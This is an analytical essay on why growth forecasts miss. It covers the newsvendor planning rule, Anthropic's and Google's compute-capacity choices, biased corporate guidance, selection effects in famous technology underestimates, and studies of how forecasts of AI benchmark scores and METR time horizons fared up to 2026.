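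But the method puts no upper limit on growth, even though every market eventually has one. Refitted in 2000 to the previous five years of data, it would have forecast about 5.8 billion mobile subscribers for 2005. Even in 2010, ITU counted only 5.28 billion subscriptions.

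## What forecasters gain or lose by a high or low number

Even a forecaster with a good model may have reasons to use a number other than the one they think most likely. A company loses money in different ways by building too many data centres or too few, so it may plan for more or less demand than it expects. Companies also give forecasts to investors and regulators, and can gain from how those audiences react.

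### The newsvendor rule

A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, and a company that orders data centres years ahead has a similar one. *Newsvendor Decisions under Stochastic and Strategic Uncertainties* (2025) explains that an unsold newspaper costs the seller what they paid for it, while a missed sale costs the profit on one newspaper.

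The seller should keep adding papers until the expected loss from the last one going unsold equals the expected loss from not having it. If F is the chance that demand falls below capacity, this happens when F × (cost of idle capacity) = (1 − F) × (cost of shortage), with both costs counted per unit. Rearranged, the rule is

F = cost of shortage / (cost of shortage + cost of idle capacity)

If the two costs are equal, F is one half and the company should plan for median demand. Suppose the median forecast is fourfold growth, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in natural logarithms, which gives roughly a two-thirds chance of growth between twofold and eightfold. The company should then plan for growth of 4 × e^(0.7z), where z is the plan's distance from the median in standard deviations, negative if the plan is below the median. For F = 25%, z is −0.67.

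| Cost per unit | F | Right plan | Log error if growth is fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle capacity costs 9 times as much | 10% | 1.6-fold | +1.3 |
| Idle capacity costs 3 times as much | 25% | 2.5-fold | +0.7 |
| Equal | 50% | 4-fold | 0 |
| Shortage costs 3 times as much | 75% | 6.4-fold | −0.7 |
| Shortage costs 9 times as much | 90% | 9.8-fold | −1.3 |

A company that planned for 2.5-fold growth and got fourfold was not surprised, because its median forecast was fourfold and it expected to run short three times out of four.

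The rule can't easily explain the largest errors. Motorola's 1991 forecast of mobile subscribers was about a seventh of the outcome. In this example, planning for a seventh of median demand would be right only if idle capacity cost more than 350 times as much as shortage. With twice the uncertainty, which is plausible for a forecast nine years ahead, it would still have to cost about 11 times as much.

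People also don't follow the rule exactly. In experiments, according to the same paper, they tend to order an amount between average demand and the best quantity, apparently because they start from the average and adjust too little. Average growth in the example is 5.1-fold, higher than the median because very high outcomes pull it up. A planner who should choose 2.5-fold might therefore choose something between 2.5 and 5.1, so an outsider can't infer what the planner believed from the plan.

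### How much computing power to buy

Anthropic has to choose its computing capacity one to two years ahead, because data centres take that long to build. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the choice to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Annualized revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. If the trend continued, it would reach about $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later.

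Amodei said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of computing power to match tenfold growth, even revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt it. Revenue could well be lower. Fivefold growth would bring in $250 billion, and tenfold growth that came a year late would bring in $100 billion. Anthropic therefore bought enough for what Amodei called "pretty strong upside worlds", but not enough for tenfold growth. When it ran short a few months later, the shortage was partly the result of a risk it had knowingly accepted.

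Patel thought this caution was hard to reconcile with Amodei's prediction that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" were probably one to three years away. Such systems would be worth trillions of dollars, he argued, so a laboratory that expected them should buy all the capacity it could. Amodei replied that his prediction was about the technology, and that the revenue might take another year or two, or conceivably five. A company that could be ruined by buying capacity a year too early might therefore buy little even if it strongly believed in rapid progress.

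Amodei had described the policy more precisely in December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* reports that Anthropic wanted to buy an amount it could pay for even in a "10th percentile" scenario. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, Amodei did not know whether the next year's revenue would be $20 billion or $50 billion, and he said the company's margins determined how much buffer it had.

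Margins matter because a company that earns well over a dollar per dollar of computing can pay for capacity it doesn't fully use. In a simplified example that Amodei gave Patel, $100 billion of computing power supports $150 billion of revenue, with half of the computing used for research. Sales could then fall a third short of the plan and still cover the bill. Growth at the 10th percentile in the table is 1.6-fold, so a company with these margins could plan for about 2.4-fold. With the $2.08 of revenue per dollar of computing that Anthropic earned in the second quarter of 2026, it could plan for 3.4-fold. (Both figures ignore salaries and other costs.)

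A company that ignored the risk of bankruptcy would plan for much more growth. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers and had $16.3 billion in revenue. If extra sales were as profitable as the average, each dollar of missing capacity would have cost about $5.80 in lost profit. If each dollar of idle capacity loses $1, the newsvendor rule gives a plan for about 8.3-fold growth. The rule assumes that every idle unit costs the same, but the unit that bankrupts the company costs far more.

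The shortage cost less than this, because Anthropic could rent capacity at short notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in May 2026 Anthropic rented an entire data centre in Memphis, with 220,000 chips, from Elon Musk's company, and then doubled some of its customers' usage limits. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic said that it took delivery of $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, and that this cost "significantly more" than computing under its long contracts.

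The filing does not give the premium, but it can be roughly estimated from the company's accounts. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third. At the earlier ratio, the third-quarter bill would have been about $1.7 billion lower. If higher prices explain the whole difference, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for what would otherwise have cost $3.3 billion, a premium of about half. The true premium would be smaller if research spending rose, and larger if efficiency improved, as the filing mentions. If a missing unit costs half its normal price and an idle unit costs all of it, the rule is to plan for about threefold growth.

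Idle capacity can also cost a laboratory less than its full price, because the laboratory can use spare machines for research and make some commitments in stages. For part of its capacity, Anthropic secures data-centre space early and orders the chips later, when it knows more about its needs. Fibre companies did something similar when they laid cables and left most of the strands unlit.

Even so, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is more than the $68 billion a year Anthropic would take in if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can cut their use at little or no notice, as Kahn points out. So even the bad scenario it planned for probably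 included some growth, as the 10th percentile in the table does.

Amodei's account also served Anthropic's interests, since a company seeking investors benefits from looking careful. He was contrasting Anthropic with rivals he described as "YOLOing" (taking reckless gambles), which Sources took as a reference to OpenAI. But the later shortage is at least consistent with his account.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, weighed the risks the other way round. In July 2024 an analyst asked whether the industry might have built too much capacity by the following year. According to Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), he answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Google could use any surplus machines, which would last a long time, in its other businesses, such as Search and YouTube. Anthropic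 has fewer other uses for idle machines and less money to absorb the loss.

If shortage costs a company three times as much as idle capacity, it should plan for 6.4-fold growth in the example and run short only one time in four. Alphabet nevertheless ran short of cloud capacity in 2025 and again in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026 its cloud revenue was 82% higher than a year earlier, as Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors. Deliberate caution is therefore a poor explanation for Google's shortage. It probably underestimated demand, or could not build as fast as it wanted. (Pichai was also defending a large budget to investors, so "dramatically" may overstate what Google's planners assumed.)

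### Guidance that companies expect to beat

Listed companies have a reason to give investors low forecasts, because results that beat expectations usually please the stock market. *The Walkdown to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2001) studied analysts' forecasts of company earnings from 1983 to 1998. It found strong evidence that, after 1992, analysts started the year too optimistic and then "walked down" their estimates to a level the company could beat. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) linked this pattern to companies and managers who planned to sell shares after the results came out.

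In a 2021 survey of 357 finance chiefs, investor-relations staff and other executives, many said they gave investors guidance much more conservative than their private forecasts, according to Validea's *Earnings Guidance Is Incorrect 70% of the Time*. Not all of their errors were deliberate, however. More than three quarters thought it very likely that their results would fall within their guidance, but this happened only about 30% of the time, Bloomberg reports.

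The share of companies that beat analysts' estimates is a rough measure of the bias. Kiplinger's *Why You Should Pay Attention to Company Guidance* reports that in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 beat the revenue estimates and 81% beat the profit estimates. If estimates were as likely to be too high as too low, about half of the companies would beat them. If the errors follow a normal curve, 80% means that the typical revenue estimate is about 0.8 standard deviations too low. For a company whose revenue estimates are usually within 3% of the outcome, that is a bias of about 2.5%, a log error of +0.04.

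This incentive can explain small errors shortly before results, such as Anthropic's forecast of $10.9 billion for a quarter in which it made $11.6 billion, but not forecasts that were too low by a factor of seven. At the start of the year, it tends to push forecasts up instead. It also doesn't explain why the cloud companies forecast too little capital expenditure, since investors seldom welcome spending above the forecast.

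### Suppliers, regulators and fundraisers

Equipment suppliers gain when their customers expect rapid growth. Mobile operators gain when regulators expect it, because expected traffic is the main argument for releasing more radio spectrum. Regulators and ministries that want more spectrum for mobile networks can also use high forecasts to argue for it. These incentives favor high forecasts, but past forecasts show no consistent effect.

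Cisco's 2012 forecasts of mobile data were too high, and so was the Chinese estimate in the ITU's 2015 report, which was meant to inform spectrum planning. But the UMTS Forum's forecast was far too low, even though its industry also wanted spectrum. Motorola, an equipment supplier, gave the lowest of the five 1995 subscriber forecasts that Kelly collected. A supplier may even prefer to publish a low forecast to avoid attracting competitors, as Mallinson suspected Ericsson of doing.

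A better measure would compare two forecasts from the same organisation, one for outsiders and one for its own use. The nearest case is AT&T, whose WorldNet service gave customers a figure for Internet growth five times what AT&T's researchers had measured (a log error of −2.3 after one year). But WorldNet's managers did not know about the research, so the gap does not measure deliberate exaggeration.

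Fundraising also rewards high projections, because investors pay more for a company they expect to grow quickly. Yet the revenue forecasts that OpenAI gave investors in 2022 were too low, and so was even the optimistic version of the forecast that Anthropic gave them in early 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic was still beating its own growth targets, while OpenAI was reportedly missing its internal ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

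A company that needs to raise money every year has a reason not to exaggerate too much, since the next investors will compare its results with its last forecast. A company that sells shares to the public must also describe its risks, and investors may sue if it plays them down. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it expects its growth rate to fall over time. This warning is partly legal caution, so it is a poor guide to what the company's managers expect.

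Profit forecasts are even harder to interpret. Amodei told Patel that laboratories make a profit when they have underestimated demand and a loss when they have overestimated it. In the simplified example, if customers use three quarters of the $100 billion of computing, the laboratory earns $225 billion in revenue but has only $25 billion of computing left for research. If they use one quarter, it earns $75 billion and loses $25 billion, but has $75 billion of computing left for research. Patel asked whether Anthropic's forecast of a profit in 2028 meant that it planned to buy too little computing. Amodei said it did not, and that the forecast was the company's best attempt under great uncertainty.

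### Companies with an old business to protect

A company that earns its money from an older technology may prefer to believe that a new one will stay small. AT&T ran most of America's fixed telephone lines when it made or commissioned its forecast of 900,000 mobile subscribers. This incentive pushes forecasts down, which is consistent with the forecast being too low.

But consultancies and the ITU, which had no telephone network to protect, also made forecasts that were far too low. So did Donald Porter, whose company sold mobile service. His 1984 forecast had almost the same yearly log error as AT&T's.

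AT&T's later forecast allows a crude comparison with its earlier one. By 1995 AT&T had bought McCaw's cellular business and stood to gain from mobile growth. It forecast 300 million subscribers worldwide, the second-highest figure on Kelly's list, and its yearly error had fallen from +0.35 to +0.21. Motorola's interests had not changed in this way, and its error stayed at about +0.3 between 1991 and 1995. The purchase may have helped AT&T's accuracy, but the company also had 15 more years of evidence that people wanted mobile phones.

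## Whether the famous underestimates are typical

AT&T's forecast of 900,000 mobile subscribers is famous because mobile phones became so widely used. If they had remained a luxury, nobody would remember the number. Collections of old forecasts about technologies that everybody now uses will therefore contain mostly underestimates, even if forecasters as a group overestimate as often as they underestimate. This is a selection effect, because people picked the cases by their outcome.

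### What picking winners does to the average error

Suppose that many forecasters each predict how much a different technology will grow over ten years. Let f be the base-2 logarithm of the forecast growth, so that a forecast of eightfold growth has f = 3, and let y be the same logarithm for actual growth. The log error e is the difference between them, so

y = f + e

Suppose also that the forecasters are unbiased. Their errors average zero and have nothing to do with how much growth they forecast. Let V_f be the variance of the forecasts and V_e the variance of the errors (variance is the square of the standard deviation). Because f and e are independent, the variance of y is V_f + V_e, and the errors contribute V_e of it. For technologies whose log growth turned out to be y, the average error is therefore

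average e = (y − m) × V_e / (V_f + V_e)

Here m is the average log growth of all the technologies. The formula is exact if forecasts and errors are normally distributed. The fraction is the share of an unusually high outcome that comes from forecasting error, and it is always positive.

The effect can be strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the typical technology grows fourfold in ten years (m = 2), the forecasts have a standard deviation of one doubling, and the errors have a standard deviation of two doublings. The fraction is then 4 / (1 + 4), or 80%.

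| Actual growth in ten years | Average forecast | Average log error |
|---|---|---|
| 128-fold | 8-fold | +4.0 |
| 16-fold | 5.3-fold | +1.6 |
| 4-fold | 4-fold | 0 |
| None | 3-fold | −1.6 |
| Falls to an eighth | 2-fold | −4.0 |

About one technology in 80 grows 128-fold or more. A historian who studied only those would find forecasts that were typically at least 16 times too low, and might conclude that forecasters can't imagine rapid growth. A historian who studied only failed products would find forecasts that were typically too high, even though the same unbiased forecasters made both sets.

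Whether selection can explain a particular miss depends on how large ordinary forecast errors are. If their standard deviation is two doublings, about one unbiased forecast in 14 would be as low as Motorola's 1991 forecast of mobile subscribers, which was 2.9 doublings below the actual number. If it is one doubling, about one in 500 would be. We can't determine from famous cases which standard deviation is closer to the truth.

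Repeated underestimates are weaker evidence of bias, or of a failure to learn, than they seem. Motorola's 1991 and 1995 forecasts for 2000 were both too low. But choosing mobile phones for the size of their market in 2000 makes it likely that growth exceeded expectations in both periods, because both contributed to that size. Similarly, the ten low subscriber forecasts count as little more than one case, because they all concern the same technology and most were wrong for the same reasons.

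The derivation assumes that forecasters have allowed for their own errors. If each forecast is instead the true outcome plus the forecaster's own independent mistake, selecting successful technologies creates no bias, but selecting bold forecasts does. Suppose that outcomes have a standard deviation of two doublings and mistakes a standard deviation of one. A forecast of 128-fold growth would then be twice the outcome on average. Real forecasts probably contain both kinds of error, so they will tend to be too high on a list of predicted breakthroughs and too low on a list of successful technologies.

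Quotations are selected even more harshly, because people repeat the ones that sound most foolish. Bill Gates has denied saying that 640 kilobytes of memory ought to be enough for anybody. The remark that there is a world market for about five computers is usually attributed to Thomas Watson of IBM in 1943, but it is probably apocryphal, as nobody has found good evidence that he made it. By contrast, Watson's son, who succeeded him at IBM, saw no "real limit to the growth of the computer industry" in 1968, according to *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a collection of extracts from a 1989 book by the marketing scholar Steven Schnaars.

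### Forecasts gathered without regard to outcome

A 1986 article by Schnaars and Conrad Berenson reviewed a sample of technology forecasts from the previous 20 years. Fewer than one in four had come true, according to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*. Schnaars and Berenson blamed forecasters who were too taken with the technology or followed the mood of the time, and did not ask what customers wanted. Schnaars's book, *Megamistakes*, put the share of accurate forecasts at about 20%, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts* reports, and called most growth forecasts "grossly optimistic".

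The article is better evidence than the book, which relies heavily on notable failures. But even the article dealt with markets that somebody had expected to grow, and a forecast like AT&T's 900,000 would hardly put a market in that group. The article's finding is about enthusiastic forecasts, which may well fail more often than others.

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and counted it as accurate if its average rating was one of the top two grades. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45% were accurate by this measure. The experts gave high ratings to the pervasive business use of computers and to direct satellite broadcasts, and the lowest to human hibernation and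 to digging with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these forecasts. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but noticed that they had a separate list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds of up to five to one. Those odds imply a probability of 83%, so they must have been surer than that of the main list. If so, they were far too confident. The errors in such a list can only be overestimates, because the list leaves out any technology that the forecasters failed to imagine.

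Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, while no more than 50% were correct in any of the eight other fields, which included health, aerospace and defence.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholar's book, a US Army project and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons fired at visible targets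 scored lowest, at 0.50.

The standard was fairly generous. A statement counted as true if any developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or even an experimental system in use, whether or not an army owned one. A forecast for 2020 also counted as a success if the technology appeared in 2003, although the forecaster had underestimated the speed of progress. But Kott and Perconti turned cautious statements ("it is possible, if sufficient progress is made") into flat predictions, which were more likely to fail. They did not count technologies that the forecasters had missed, and they consider this the most serious limitation of the study.

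Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, did test timing, on roughly 300 forecasts. They counted a forecast as right only if it missed the date by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this stricter test, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Wrong forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, which Fye and colleagues could not explain from their data.

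Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, repeated the exercise for long-term forecasts in several fields in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, verified the outcomes of 435 and analysed 423. By the 30% rule, 37% of the technology forecasts were right, compared with 41% of the population forecasts and 18% of the economic ones. Mullins estimated that random guesses would have been right 21% of the time. Forecasts that extended numerical trends were right 49% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 17%.

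Mullins also found that forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late. But this covers only the 236 forecasts whose events had happened, since an event that hasn't happened has no date to compare. Many of the other 187 probably predicted developments that never came, and if so, the full set leans toward expecting too much too soon.

The expert forecasts in Mullins's data show the selection effect clearly. Only 19 of the 58 events they predicted had happened. Those 19 came about six years *earlier* on average than the experts had expected. Anyone who looked only at the successes would conclude that experts are too cautious, although two thirds of what they predicted had not happened at all. (Nearly all these forecasts come from one 1964 study, and a few described things that arguably already existed, such as a light rocket weapon for soldiers, which may exaggerate the six years.)

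The same forecasters can overestimate some technologies and underestimate others. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked at 40 "breakthrough" technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* chose in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. Seven were too vague to score. Of the other 33, only four had markets of more than $10 billion by about 2015, and 21 were below $1 billion. The magazine had left out eight technologies whose markets passed $10 billion, including smartphones ($400 billion) and cloud computing ($175 billion).

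Funk considers these omissions a bigger problem than the small markets, but they are harder to interpret. Funk found them by looking for technologies that had become large, which is selection by outcome. The editors could also list only ten technologies a year, so leaving out smartphones was not a forecast that they would stay small. The 21 small markets are stronger evidence because the editors had predicted that those technologies would have a "profound impact on the economy".

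### Insiders who expected too much

Most of the forecasters in these studies were futurists, officials, academics or journalists. NASA is an exception because it builds the technology it forecasts. Mullins found that 34 of the 65 forecasts (52%) in two NASA documents were right, a higher share than for technology forecasts in general. But NASA relied partly on numerical trends and had some control over what the American space programme would build, so its higher score doesn't show that insiders judge better.

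AT&T, which famously underestimated mobile phones, had greatly overestimated video calls. It had worked on its Picturephone since at least the 1930s, and Bell Labs staff wrote in 1969 that it might benefit people as much as the telephone had. That year a study for AT&T by the Institute for the Future, a research organisation, predicted that the United States would have 3 million picturephones in 1985, bringing in $5 billion a year. That is about $140 a month for each phone, a great deal of money at the time.

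Very few customers ever used the picturephone service. Schnaars gives no count for 1985, but if there had been as many as 10,000 picturephones, the log error would have been −8.2, larger in magnitude than the error in the 900,000 forecast (+6.9). Schnaars blames the high price, but also thinks people had little wish to see each other during routine calls.

Office equipment makers were similarly hopeful about the fax machine. In 1968, when businesses used about 4,000 of them for correspondence, one executive predicted sales of 500,000 within a few years. A machine could send only about ten pages a day, and sales did not take off as predicted. They reached nearly 300,000 in 1987, so the forecast was still too high by a factor of 1.7 nearly two decades later (−0.7). In 1984 analysts expected the computerphone, a desk telephone combined with a personal computer, to become a $1 billion market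 within a few years, but that market never appeared.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) describes a more recent case. In 2016, several major car companies said that cars able to drive themselves without supervision in some conditions would be on the market, or close to it, by 2021, but they were not. This account comes from Allyn-Feuer's own list of correct predictions, which is also a selected sample, and it gives no numbers to score.

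These cases, like telepoint and the fibre glut, show that insiders can expect too much of a new technology as well as too little. Forecasters who underestimated the cost of nuclear power also expected too much of the technology.

### Field, stage of growth and horizon

Forecasts about computing and communications stand out for their accuracy in four of these bodies of evidence, those of Schnaars, Albright, Fye and, for military uses, Kott and Perconti. Schnaars wrote that computing was the only industry in which dazzling predictions had consistently come true. Albright attributes this to capabilities that were already rising and costs that were already falling steadily in 1967, which let forecasters see the trend. Schnaars similarly argued that accuracy depends less on the speed of change than on whether change continues in one direction.

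This seems to conflict with Farmer and Lafond, who found that the costs of fast-improving technologies are harder to predict. But they tested predictions of cost, rather than of when a product will exist. If the cost of computing falls tenfold in five years, a product whose cost was underestimated by a factor of two arrives only about a year and a half late, so a prediction that it will exist by 2000 can still be right. For a technology that improves by 2% a year, the same error takes 35 years to make up.

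Steady improvement makes optimistic forecasts in computing more likely to come true, but numerical forecasts in the field aren't necessarily too low. They were clearly too high for internet traffic after 1996 and for the videotex services of the early 1980s, which offered banking and databases on a home screen but never became popular in the United States.

The stage of growth probably matters as much as the field. Before a product has many buyers, forecasters often expect too much, as they did for picturephones, computerphones and most of *Technology Review*'s breakthroughs. The most striking low forecasts often concern products that were already selling quickly, such as mobile phones in the 1990s and AI services since 2023. At that stage, some causes of low forecasts have nothing to do with which examples become famous. Van den Bulte and Lilien found that estimates of a market's eventual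 size were too low even in simulated markets, although the bias was modest.

But none of the studies above measured numerical forecasts at this later stage. A fair test would take every product whose sales had, say, doubled in the past year, collect the forecasts made at that point and check the accuracy of them all, including those for products that then stalled. Until someone does this, the claim that insiders underestimate technologies already in rapid growth rests mostly on examples that kept growing.

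Short forecasts are more reliable than long ones, though the evidence is not uniform. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* found that 80% of the magazine's outlooks correctly predicted an industry's general direction for the coming year. Fye and colleagues found that success rates dropped sharply beyond ten years, but Mullins, using the same 30% rule, found rates of 34% at ten years, 34% at 11–20 years and 37% beyond that. The rule allows a forecast to miss by 30% of its length, which is three years on a ten-year forecast and nine on a 30-year one, so an equal success rate still means much larger errors in years for longer forecasts.

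Neither study found that longer-range forecasts err more in one direction. But the time allowed affects which forecasts count as failures. Picturephones and computerphones, which Schnaars counted as failures, eventually arrived as smartphones and webcams. Funk's data put natural language processing, software that handles human language, at $1–5 billion around 2015, a modest result for a technology *Technology Review* had picked in 2001. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was taking in more than that every month.

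## How forecasts of AI capability have fared

Since 2021, researchers have run contests and surveys in which people forecast how well AI models will do on fixed tests. The organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers and scored them all, which largely avoids the selection effect that distorts collections of famous quotations. Forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly models would master the tests. Forecasts of how much AI would speed up people's work have been less consistent, and some were too high.

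### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Most scores are percentages, so the log error is misleading near the top of the scale. If someone forecasts 90% and a model reaches 99%, the log error is only +0.14, although the model makes a tenth as many mistakes as expected. Comparing the odds of success, p / (1 − p), avoids this. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 and 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so the log error in the odds is +3.5.

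In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through Hypermind, a crowd forecasting platform. One of them, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics contests. Models could solve 7% of the problems at the time, and the forecasters expected them to solve 52% several years later. Steinhardt was startled and doubted that his own range would have reached 50%.

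By mid-2022 a Google model had scored 50.3%, about what the forecasters had predicted, but years earlier than they expected. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the true results lay in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, so they had thought such fast progress very unlikely. The experts Steinhardt talked to had also underestimated it. Progress fell short of the forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, a test of robustness.

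The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts in various fields and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. This is weak evidence about AI specialists, because the 38 questions also covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons.

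Benchmark forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. Participants in a late-2024 survey predicted the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. The medians and results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Benchmark | Score at time of survey | Median forecast | Result | Log error | Log error in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.0 | – |
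| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The FrontierMath forecast may be less remarkable than it looks, because some forecasters may have known part of the answer. OpenAI's o3 model, released around the time of the survey, had already raised the best score from 2% to 24%.

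Participants in the same survey were further off on revenue, underestimating the AI laboratories' combined total by a factor of about two. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who took part, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts were also much too low on revenue, but somewhat too high on benchmarks. This is the reverse of the common view that people underestimate test scores and overestimate usefulness.

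Models improved much faster on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese technology news site QbitAI reported, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Extrapolating the progress of 2025 would not have predicted a Tier 4 score of 97.6%. The odds of success on the FrontierMath problems in the survey rose about 34-fold in a year, and at that rate the Tier 4 score would have reached about 76% in September 2026. The log error of that extrapolation is only +0.4 for the score but +3.7 for the odds, because a model that scores 97.6% fails a tenth as often as one that scores 76%.

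In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also began surveying a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. If spread evenly over the 15 years, the 60% would be about 4% a year. One early success doesn't prove that 60% was too low, but it suggests that the experts expected slower progress.

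### METR's time horizon

Benchmarks that models quickly master are of little use for long-term forecasts, so many forecasters use a measure with no upper limit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of task they can complete. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability.

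METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. By early 2026 growth looked more like tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), which forecast that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

Some forecasts of the horizon were too high. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonably good arguments that it could reach eight hours by August 2025, but acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that it had not. Even in January 2026, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was about five hours, so the log error of the eight-hour scenario was worse than −0.7. Progress had still sped up, as the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

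Forecasts for 2026 were too low. In January, Cotra predicted that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra had raised the figure in case the recent acceleration was real. A month later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after a model with a five-hour horizon.

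In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast "much too conservative", and Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. If that guess is right, the log error is more than +2.1, and even the 80th percentile was too low by more than a factor of two (+1.3). Cotra had by then joined METR, so access to the people who made the measurements did not prevent the error.

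The expert panel's forecasts were out of date within weeks. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

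After that, even the old seven-month doubling time would have brought the horizon to 6.7 hours by the end of the year, a log error of +1.0 for the experts. A four-month doubling time would have brought it to about 12 hours (+1.8). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, inferred a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September (+3.0) from models' scores on other benchmarks. That would mean the horizon had doubled every five weeks since May, so the estimate may well be too high.

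The experts had also given models an even chance of reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters had given them an even chance of doing so by 2028. Assuming the horizon doubled every four months after the Mythos result, models would have passed eight hours in October 2026.

These errors come partly from measurement. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) had already increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by March the test was again almost too easy to measure the newest models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with harder and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting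 harder to measure".

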